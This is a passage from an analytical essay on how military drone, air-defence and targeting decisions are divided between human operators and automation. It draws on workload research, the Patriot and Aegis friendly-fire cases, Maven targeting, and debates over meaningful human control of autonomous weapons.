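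The number of vehicles may not be the main source of work. DRONELIFE (2026) reported that, according to research from a July 2025 meeting of a working group on multi-aircraft operations, communication requirements changed workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. NASA's account of the meeting lists a session on the "effects (or lack thereof)" of the number of aircraft. Samantha Emerson, who leads a NASA contract on the subject, also pointed to the density of other air traffic and the size of the area the operator watches. This research concerns civil airspace, but it probably applies elsewhere too. An operator may need fewer conversations to supervise ten drones over an empty sea than two near a busy airport. In the formula, each conversation either lengthens the interaction time or interrupts the neglect time.

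In *Human Performance Modeling*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Andrews (2020) found a similar pattern in a fighter cockpit. Andrews used IMPRINT to simulate a pilot who directs drones while also flying and fighting. He compared five arrangements over sets of 1,000 simulated battles and recorded the pilot's workload and how many drones and enemy aircraft survived. Workload peaked when the pilot had the most communicating to do. Andrews warned that communication might be delayed or suffer during air-to-air combat, when the drones may need it most.

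Andrews concluded that a pilot could command up to three drones against four enemy aircraft with an acceptable workload, provided the drones could carry out broad tactical orders as well as steering commands. This prediction is about simulated pilots and depends on a judgement about how much workload is acceptable. It doesn't establish that a fourth drone would be too many.

Fan-out shows why a fighter pilot should be able to supervise fewer drones than a ground operator. If flying takes half the pilot's time, the other half is enough for 3.5 of the drones in the first example, instead of seven. If the pilot should also be busy no more than 70% of the time, only 20% is left for drones, which is enough for 1.4.

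Adding a second operator doesn't double the number either, because the two have to coordinate. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation to test how the complexity of flying several remotely piloted aircraft grows when more than one operator shares them, with a task load that starts at two aircraft. Suppose that each one-minute interaction takes 20 seconds longer because the operator has to tell a colleague about it. Each person's fan-out falls from 7 to 360/80 + 1 = 5.5, so the pair can supervise 11 drones instead of 14. Dividing the drones so that the operators rarely need to talk would recover most of the loss, but then neither could easily help when the other was overloaded.

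Most safety regulators allow a crew only one remotely piloted aircraft at a time, according to Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023) in *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*. American rules for small civil drones also allow one aircraft per person, unless the operator has a waiver. Marshall, Sanderson and Neal propose studying future crews by analysing the work, modelling it, and then running experiments with people, so that each method can make up for limits in the one before.

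### Changing the allocation during a mission

An operator who can manage seven drones on a quiet patrol may manage only three in combat. Planners can limit the operator to three at all times, or they can use adaptive automation, in which the software takes over more of the work when the operator is busy and returns it afterwards. Laboratory studies that Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan reviewed in the mid-2000s found that adaptive automation could improve performance and situation awareness and lower workload. It is difficult to decide when the software should take over work and when it should return it.

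The simplest trigger is an event. Someone supervising several drones has a light workload while they cruise or circle and a heavy one while they approach a target, so the software could take on more as the approach begins. Operators can learn such a rule and expect the change, but it covers only events that the designers foresaw and applies equally to experts and beginners. The trigger can also be a clock. For example, the software might hand back control for part of every hour to keep the operator alert.

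Software triggered by a drop in the operator's performance, such as slower reactions or more mistakes, can respond to events that nobody predicted, but by then the operator is already struggling. The software may also get only occasional readings of performance, and a measure that suits one task often doesn't suit another. A model that forecasts overload from the coming workload could trigger the software sooner, but Cummings and colleagues note that such models are costly and hard to develop.

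Physiological signs, such as heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, can be measured continuously and aren't tied to one task, but they are noisy and differ greatly between people. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which software using 43 physiological measurements classified people's states with more than 85% accuracy, but they knew of no system that had moved from the laboratory to operations. More recently, Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological data with records of what operators were doing to estimate their workload, and used the estimate to trigger assistance.

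Software that is 85% accurate would still cause many needless switches. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 10 minutes out of 200, and the software classifies 85% of both overloaded and normal minutes correctly. It will detect 8.5 of the overloaded minutes and raise a false alarm in 28.5 of the normal ones, so more than three-quarters of its alarms will be wrong.

Even an accurate trigger can make the allocation swing back and forth. The software takes over a task, the operator's workload drops, the software hands the task back, and workload rises again. Designers can prevent this by using separate thresholds, for example taking over at a workload of 70 and handing back only below 50. They also have to decide how much of a task to hand over. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared performance and heart rate as triggers, and also compared transferring a whole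 function with changing only part of it.

Someone or something also needs the authority to switch. If the operator decides, there are fewer surprises, but an overloaded operator has to notice the overload and find time to act on it. If the computer proposes a switch and the operator must approve it, the operator has another request to read when already busy. Under human veto, the computer switches unless the operator objects. This helps when the operator is too busy to respond, but the operator may not realise that anything has changed. In *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, Penney (2022), a former fighter pilot, argues that drones should be designed around the people who lead them, and that pilots should be able to adjust their control over drones in flight, especially when they are busy or the situation is confusing. Pilots could make this easier by agreeing before take-off which switches the software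 may make alone.

Switching takes time as well. An operator who takes back a task has to work out what the drones are doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that this reorientation was part of their interaction waits, but they couldn't measure it, because cursor movements don't show when someone has understood a situation. Suppose that handing route planning to the computer saves the operator 10 seconds a minute, but the operator needs 40 seconds to take in the change. It takes four minutes to make up that time. If taking the task back requires another 40 seconds, handing it over saves time only if the busy period lasts more than eight minutes, which is longer than many fights would last.

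Surprise can endanger a drone as well as waste time. If an operator believes the computer is still replanning routes after it has handed the job back, nobody will redirect a drone heading for a new missile site. The drone is then in the kind of unnoticed wait that reduced capacity most in the 2008 experiment.

### Calculating when to switch

Giele, Mioch and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, choose a robot's level of autonomy for each task using a model that includes the person's workload and the extra coordination that switching requires. *A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation* (Byeon, Choi and Hwang, 2024) offers a more general method. The analyst lists all possible allocations, simulates the team's work under them by trial and error, and then finds the best one for each situation. A situation includes the physical conditions,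 the information available and the person's workload. The criteria are task performance, workload and coherence, which roughly means whether each party's functions belong together.

The result is a policy for when to use each allocation, instead of one allocation for the whole mission. In a simplified example with invented figures, an operator who reroutes delivery drones by hand gets 90% of parcels there on time when calm and 60% when busy. With the computer rerouting them, 82% arrive on time in both conditions. If the operator is busy half the time, the averages are as follows.

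| Policy | Parcels on time |
|---|---|
| Operator always reroutes | 75% |
| Computer always reroutes | 82% |
| Operator when calm, computer when busy | 86% |

Switching is best, but it beats leaving the job to the computer throughout by only four points. If confusion after each switch lowered the score by more than that, leaving the job to the computer would be better. An analyst who compared switching only with the unaided operator would see a gain of 11 points and might miss that risk.

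*A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation* demonstrates the method on a drone fleet delivering supplies after a disaster, with a computer model in place of the operator. The resulting policy is therefore best for that simulated operator. A real operator who tires faster, or distrusts the computer and checks everything it does, might need a different policy. The model makes it easy to try many policies, but trials with people are still needed to measure how much the switches burden operators.

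*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, a proposal from three British universities, adds trust to the calculation. Each member of a team, human or machine, keeps a trust score for every teammate and updates it during the mission. The score covers capability (whether the teammate can do the job now), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it keeps to the team's goals and legal and ethical limits). If the most capable teammate has a low score, the job may go to the next most suitable one.

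In the demonstration, four simulated agents explore a maze. The researchers turned the four ratings from interdependence analysis into numbers, from 3 for a function an agent can perform without help to 0 for one it can't perform. The agents' trust in each other rises and falls as the simulation runs.

Adding up the capability scores hides important differences between agents. The token collector and a general-purpose agent both total 9, but every agent except the collector scores 0 for gathering tokens. If its teammates stopped trusting the collector, no other agent could take over that task. The researchers based the scores on assumptions about each role, and no people took part. For a military team, the harder problem would be setting the scores from evidence and deciding how many failures should pass before a drone is taken off a task.

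The Air Force is still gathering such evidence. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a simulator for studying how to shift tasks between people and machines based on factors such as workload, fatigue, trust and doctrine. It also reports initial data from a pilot study.

### Drone wingmen and swarms

The Air Force wants drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, and expectations about the number per pilot have been high. Penney cited industry studies in which six or seven drones accompanied each piloted aircraft. In The Drive's *How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying And Learn To Love* (2022), an engineer at the defence company Raytheon said one pilot in one of its programmes had been "essentially controlling" four drones in a combat-relevant mission. He did not name the customer or say how hard the pilot had to work.

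In mid-2025, the Air Force reported a training event at Eglin Air Force Base in which an F-16C pilot and an F-15E crew each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones. Three flights with F-22 fighters, between October 2025 and October 2026, used one drone each. In the first, the pilot controlled an MQ-20 drone from a tablet in the cockpit. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reported that an executive at the drone's maker, General Atomics, admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. For a second flight in February 2026, engineers replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) reported that the pilot ordered the drone to move its waypoints, fly combat patrols and take on simulated threats.

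In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the two drones the Air Force has chosen for production. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* explains that the pilot gave broad tactical instructions and the drone's software determined how to carry them out. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or combat tasks the drone performed, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

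The F-22 flights show that a pilot can give orders to a drone from a fighter's cockpit, and that the drone can interpret them. They provide little evidence about fan-out, because nobody has published how long the drone could be left alone or how long each order took. The flights also involved only one drone, which might have to wait while the pilot deals with the fighter, but not while the pilot deals with other drones. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists jamming and lost communications among the conditions still to be tested. The number of drones per pilot matters to the Air Force because it plans a fleet of 1,000. If all of them flew at once, they would need 1,000 fighters at one drone each, or 167 at six each.

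One person can supervise far more robots in a swarm because each order goes to a whole group. An operator who could supervise five groups of 20 robots would be supervising 100. *GURU* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots, though their workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. Group orders also don't deal with individual robots' problems, such as a flat battery or a lost signal. If each of 100 robots needs one minute of attention every 100 minutes for such problems, they take up all of one person's time.

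Newer software makes giving orders easier and quicker. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator can type a sentence asking drones to check some houses for fire, and receive the locations and pictures of any incidents. The software writes the plan, and a separate AI agent for each drone checks what that drone finds. A test with one to five drones produced a simple rule for predicting how long a mission will take, which helps the operator decide how many to send. The test measured how much time extra drones save, but not how many drones one person can supervise when several go wrong.

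The number of robots can also change during a mission, as some break down and others join. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) addresses these changes, whereas fan-out assumes a fixed number.

The headline ratio for a swarm usually counts only the person giving the orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the team that ran a swarm of cheap ground and air robots in a DARPA programme. After five large field experiments, the team had settled into five roles. A commander planned the mission, an operator directed the robots and reported what they found, and an engineer monitored the swarm's health. In the field, an operations officer led support staff. Counting only the operator would greatly underestimate how many people this swarm needed, as it would for a Predator patrol, which needs 170.

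## How much is left to the machine in air defence and targeting?

Designers began automating air defence early because a crew that takes a minute to decide may not survive an attack. The American think tank CNAS (2021) traces the US effort to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of atomic bombers.

Two American systems, both in service since the 1980s, divide the decision to fire between operator and machine in different ways. Patriot is the Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, and Aegis is the Navy's combat system for warships.

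| System and setting | Who decides to fire | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | The operator, with the computer's advice | The system holds fire |
| Patriot, automatic | The computer, subject to the operator's veto | The system fires |
| Aegis, no automatic rule covers the target | The crew | The ship holds fire |
| Aegis, an automatic rule covers the target | The computer, under a rule the crew set beforehand | The system does what the rule specifies |

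The rules in Aegis, called doctrine statements, define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions, according to a naval training manual hosted by Integrated Publishing. A crew could, for instance, let the computer act against anything fast and low that is heading for the ship, and keep every decision about high-flying aircraft for itself. This resembles the air base's option of leaving only the clear cases to the computer. It also means that people make part of the decision in advance, before they know exactly what will appear on the radar.

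Patriot is much less flexible. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls its automatic mode mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that its logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was built to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where it could hit few friendly aircraft and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates lower, in airspace full of friendly traffic.

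The Army did something like a trade-space analysis at the start. Studies that Hawley took part in before Patriot entered service in 1984 found the automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft, and the Army told units in its guidance not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Crews switched to automatic, and the Army came out of the war confident in that mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but couldn't persuade the people developing the system and its training. The Army later reduced both its crews' experience and their training.

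Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for this new mission. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human factors work on the system, Hawley (2007) found that designers and testers had not established which tasks automation left to operators, whether operators could do them or how to train for them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army assumed that operators would make up for this, but never tested the assumption.

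### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, though batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and almost certainly destroyed at least eight. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

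The Board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead, fewer than one warning in 200 would have been wrong. An analyst could have calculated this before the war with the expected-value formula and rough forecasts of the traffic.

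### What the Tornado's killers could check

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from American witnesses.

The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria covered many types of missile from around the world, and the aircraft met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew could have caught the mistake in several ways.

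| Possible check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that its crew could not see |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbour |
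| Waiting to see whether the track changed | Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole identification system, the unencrypted signal would not have worked either. The wider air picture was probably the more valuable check, because it didn't depend on that system.

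According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew launched the missile, so people took part in the decision. But they had to judge the system's label for the target using information that came almost entirely from the same system. A human approval step adds little under those conditions, even if the operator is paying close attention.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 review gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives three minutes from classification to the aircraft's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. The Ministry's figure is probably the safest to use for the decision itself because of the evidence its inquiry had.

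The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A rule to wait 30 seconds might have saved the aircraft if the crew had a minute to decide, but it would have been impossible if they had only ten seconds. Waiting would also have put the battery at greater risk if the target had been a real missile, and nobody appears to have scored that trade-off before the war.

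US Central Command also investigated, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators found no negligence and that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but listed those rules, the firing doctrine and the training among the causes. These findings can both be right, because a crew can follow its instructions exactly even when they divide decisions badly between the crew and the machine.

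### An improvised safeguard and the F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This in effect created a new division of decisions between operators and the machine during the war. The order to make a launcher ready now worked as human approval to fire, though it ordinarily meant something else.

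On 2 April, a battalion command post received a report of an incoming ballistic missile. Its tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning to prepare for a possible engagement. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The reported missile was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. When the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, it found a Navy F/A-18, and it killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

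The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account, given by Central Command, in which two batteries and the command post each mistook the jet for a missile and the command post ordered two missiles fired. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. Central Command did not explain in its summary how the operators confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

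The two accounts suggest different fixes. If Hawley is right, the main fault was a control arrangement in which "get ready" meant "fire", and a clearer switch or command would have helped. If Central Command's summary is right, the operators meant to fire but needed better evidence, since two batteries with the same kind of radar and software only weakly confirm each other's readings.

Hawley says an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch, but Central Command's spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Senior officers may have rejected the board's advice. Hawley thought a reprimand was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

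### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each shot. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley considers that the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles at the defended areas, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. In under two weeks, Patriot units had moved from trusting the computer to needing a distant headquarters' approval, without a measured comparison of the options in between.

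The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with better identification equipment and links between air defence systems. It called a Patriot battery on the battlefield "very much alone". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that, according to an Army briefing, twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the skills crews needed to keep track of other aircraft.

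In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, the Army tried a larger command post modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, acknowledging that two people in a van could no longer handle the decision. According to Hawley's 2007 review, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in the test. Evaluators also concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. Changing who made the decision therefore wasn't enough without also changing the training.

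By 2017, the Army had added oversight to the firing process, accepted that the computer could be wrong, and taught trainees how to question its labels. The Air Force still held the authority for any shot. But training was not substantially longer, and tests still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley had warned the Army before the 2003 incidents and led its human factors inquiry afterwards, so he has an interest in this interpretation. However, the Board reached similar conclusions about automation and training.

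Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It recommends certification before the military awards a contract. Patriot's history supports most of this claim. The Army could rewrite procedures and training, but Hawley was still describing the automatic mode as all-or-none more than thirty years after the first batteries entered service. The original advice against automatic mode was sound, so an early certificate would have helped only if someone had reviewed it when the mission changed.

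### When people make the decision

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The important data from the ship's Aegis computer system were correct, but the crew misread the airliner's height, speed and direction, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported. They believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. Captain Will Rogers judged it a threat and ordered two missiles fired.

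The Pentagon's first public statements repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* set them against the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry:

| | First official statement | Fogarty's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
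| Route | Outside its usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Fogarty blamed the stress of combat for the misreadings. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* noted that the ship had been in the Gulf only since late May and had fought its first battle that morning, against Iranian gunboats. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the findings and, in his covering memorandum to Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), withdrew the one censure that the report's reviewers had proposed.

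The computer could measure an aircraft's height correctly, but judging its intentions is much harder, so the correct reading does not show that the computer should have made the decision. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used, and an automatic rule broad enough to stop an attack from there might also have fired on the airliner. A more modest change would have been to let the computer check what people reported. If someone said that the aircraft was descending while its track was climbing, the system could have sounded a warning. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues recommended using machines as monitors in this way.

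A finding of human error does not rule out poor equipment design. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns, and the fatal 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, partly to the way the military buys systems and develops software. The Navy first blamed the destroyer's crew for the collision, but in a later review it criticised designers' tendency to add automation without considering the effect on operators trained on older equipment.

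The problem has persisted despite better technology. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which also has Aegis, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and shot one down, though the jet's crew survived. Task & Purpose reported that investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning that people did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

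Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, even with a voice on the radio calling "Stop shooting at us". A calm simulator session is therefore not enough evidence to assume that a confused crew will use its veto within 30 seconds.

There is still a case for automatic modes. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* explains that Patriot and Aegis have them because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can respond. Hawley agrees, and warns that crews who trust the computer too little could also lose such a battle by interfering. The shootdowns are evidence against using the same setting for a missile salvo and a sky full of friendly aircraft. Published accounts of the *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* mention no trade-space analysis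 of how the crew and the computer should share identification, so in both cases the trade-off is visible only in hindsight.

### Output, staff and checking in targeting

Choosing ground targets usually allows more time than stopping a missile, but the number of targets creates its own pressure. Commanders can use the time that software saves to handle more targets, reduce staff or check each target more closely.

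*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contains the best-known comparison of targeting staff. It examines the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and reports that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System could match the output of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

The comparison is between an exercise and a war, so the older cell probably had duties and interruptions that the newer one did not. It also omits the people elsewhere who maintain the software and collect its data. Most importantly, it measures output but gives no error rate for either group. Maven dominates the older method on both measures included, but an analyst would need a third, the rate of wrongly chosen targets, before rejecting the larger staff.

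The corps also set itself a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to accept or reject a target. If 20 people split the work equally, with one person per decision, they would have 72 seconds for each. That may be plenty for a tank firing in an open field. For a building in a town, it is enough time to read the software's summary, but hardly enough to look for evidence that the summary is wrong. A sensible division would give doubtful cases much more time, which requires the software to identify them.

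The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments come closer to a trade-space analysis because they compare people with and without software on the same kind of problem. Battle managers, who decide which aircraft or weapons should deal with which threat, work through simulated problems while software companies' tools propose plans. The Air Force reported that the tools in the second experiment, DASH-2, were far faster than people and had similar error rates. One company raised its share of valid plans from 70% to more than 90% with a small adjustment during the experiment.

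In the third, the Air Force reported a much larger difference in quality:

| | People alone | Best software |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 19 minutes | Up to 90% less |
| Plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% |

The table compares typical human results with the best tool's, which favours the software. A fair test would compare the average tool with the average team, or the best with the best. The results are also hard to reconcile with the second experiment, in which people and software made errors at similar rates. The tools may have improved, but harder problems or stricter scoring could explain why more than half of the human plans failed. The Air Force ran the experiments and announced the scores itself. The result would be more convincing if outside judges assessed the plans without knowing which came from software.

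Even if 97% of the software's plans are valid, a person still has to check them. If the software offers ten plans and its errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one is invalid. At 70% validity, the rate before the adjustment in the second experiment, that chance is 97%. The experiments would be more useful to a designer if they also measured how often people found the invalid plans and how well they planned after the software stopped.

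### The strikes on Iran

This kind of targeting was used on a large scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The strike on the school in Minab killed about 120 children.

Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot say with confidence what the software showed, who looked at it or whether it affected the choice of target.

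The suggested causes would call for different changes. If the target record was out of date, as the preliminary findings reported by CNN indicate, the remedy is fresher or separate evidence. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, the information existed, and the question is who had the authority to stop the strike. To establish that people relied too heavily on AI, investigators would need the system's logs, which could show whether anyone opened the underlying images and for how long.

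A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that pace doesn't show how long planners spent checking each target. They normally prepare many fixed targets before a war starts and can check a building's use months ahead. If the Minab coordinates came from a list prepared before the war, Maven's speed on the day may have had little to do with the error. If someone added the target during the campaign, how much time was available to check it becomes a central question.

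No public document shows that planners compared ways of dividing this work before the war against both a goal for output and a limit on errors, though they may have done so in secret. The Pentagon could now make the trade-off between output and errors visible by publishing how many targets each analyst handled, how many the analysts rejected, and how often a second check against newer images changed the decision.

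## Which legal and moral requirements can be traded?

Figures like these would show how the Pentagon trades speed against mistakes, but some requirements may not be tradable. In a trade-space analysis, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a poor score on a criterion, while an option that violates a constraint is ruled out whatever its other scores. Workload is a criterion, because a commander can reasonably accept busier operators in return for a better defence. No saving in staff or time makes a deliberate attack on civilians acceptable, so the ban on such attacks is a constraint.

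To tell whether a requirement can be traded, the analyst can ask what would justify breaching it. Suppose a base limits the chance of jamming a friendly aircraft to 1%, but its commander would accept 2% to save the base from destruction. The limit is then a criterion with a heavy weight. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether human control can be traded, like workload, or must always be kept, like the ban on attacking civilians.

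### The laws of war and human responsibility

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies to all weapons, however automated. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists three of the duties it places on armed forces: to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them.

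Proportionality is itself a trade-off, in which the commander weighs the civilian harm expected from an attack against its expected military advantage. But the law limits what goes into the comparison, so a commander can't justify civilian deaths by pointing to a smaller crew or a lower workload. The precautions the law requires depend on what is feasible, so a crew with an incoming missile 20 seconds away can lawfully do less checking than planners choosing a building to bomb next week.

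The same allocation of decisions may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. A ship that fires automatically at anything fast and low might comply with the law in an empty sea but not beside an airport. An analyst therefore has to judge whether an allocation is lawful under the conditions in which it will be used. The law also doesn't require an error rate of zero. A crew that takes every feasible precaution and still misidentifies an aircraft has not necessarily broken the law, which leaves room for trade-offs among lawful options.

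The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the law because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. The UN human rights office questions whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. Better software and testing could in principle resolve both objections.

A low error rate does not easily answer the argument from responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. When a weapon chooses its own targets, he reasoned, the programmer may be unable to foresee the choice, the commander didn't make it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Using such a weapon would then be wrong even if it rarely made mistakes.

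Another philosopher, Vincent Müller, replies that civilian life already has gaps in responsibility, and that we should narrow them instead of demanding that there be none. His argument is more convincing for accidents with ordinary machines than for weapons, which people build to kill. A better reply is that the commander who releases the weapon is responsible for the risk, as with artillery that may miss. But the commander is responsible only if they could have known roughly what the risk was, so predictability matters for responsibility too.

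### Judging machines by results

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no fear or anger. If a machine would kill fewer civilians for the same military result, insisting on human control would lead to more civilian deaths. Douer and Meyer expect that future weapons will "almost certainly" outperform people at telling combatants from non-combatants.

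On this view, human control is valuable for its effects, such as fewer wrong engagements. An analyst who scores those effects and also gives human control its own weight counts the same benefit twice.

In an invented example, strikes with human approval kill 8 civilians per 1,000 strikes, and automatic strikes kill 5. Requiring approval therefore means three more civilian deaths per 1,000 strikes. But if the automatic system lets commanders carry out 2,000 strikes in the time they would need for 1,000 with approval, civilian deaths rise from 8 to 10. Someone who judges by results can still defend the automatic system, perhaps because the extra strikes would shorten the war, but the lower death rate per strike isn't enough by itself.

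Judging by results also requires someone to record them. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes a Pentagon inspector general's review, released in May, of the department's work on civilian harm. The review found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a data platform had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA noted that the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongly targeting civilians. Until that ability improves, the Pentagon will struggle to show that any machine passes Arkin's test.

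Some opponents of autonomous weapons would reject even accurate ones. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, for example, wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people. A common argument is that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates the victim's dignity. Critics answer that death from an artillery shell is no more dignified. More data won't settle this disagreement, because one side treats the ban as a constraint that can't be traded for greater accuracy. Readers unsure whether they see it that way can ask whether halving the machine's error rate would change their position.

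### Designing for control

A third position is that human control comes in degrees and engineers can design for it. This is usually called "meaningful human control", which Douer and Meyer describe as giving people enough information to make conscious decisions and the ability to intervene. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The person pressing it may lack the information or time to challenge the machine.

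In 2016, Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga proposed using function allocation to make the phrase testable. In their view, the necessary amount of control is whatever lets each team member, human or machine, do its tasks with a reasonable amount of work as conditions change. The table lists some of the problems and remedies they took from Feigh and Pritchett, with a question about each for the air base that jams drones.

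| Problem | What the designer should do | Question for the air base |
|---|---|---|
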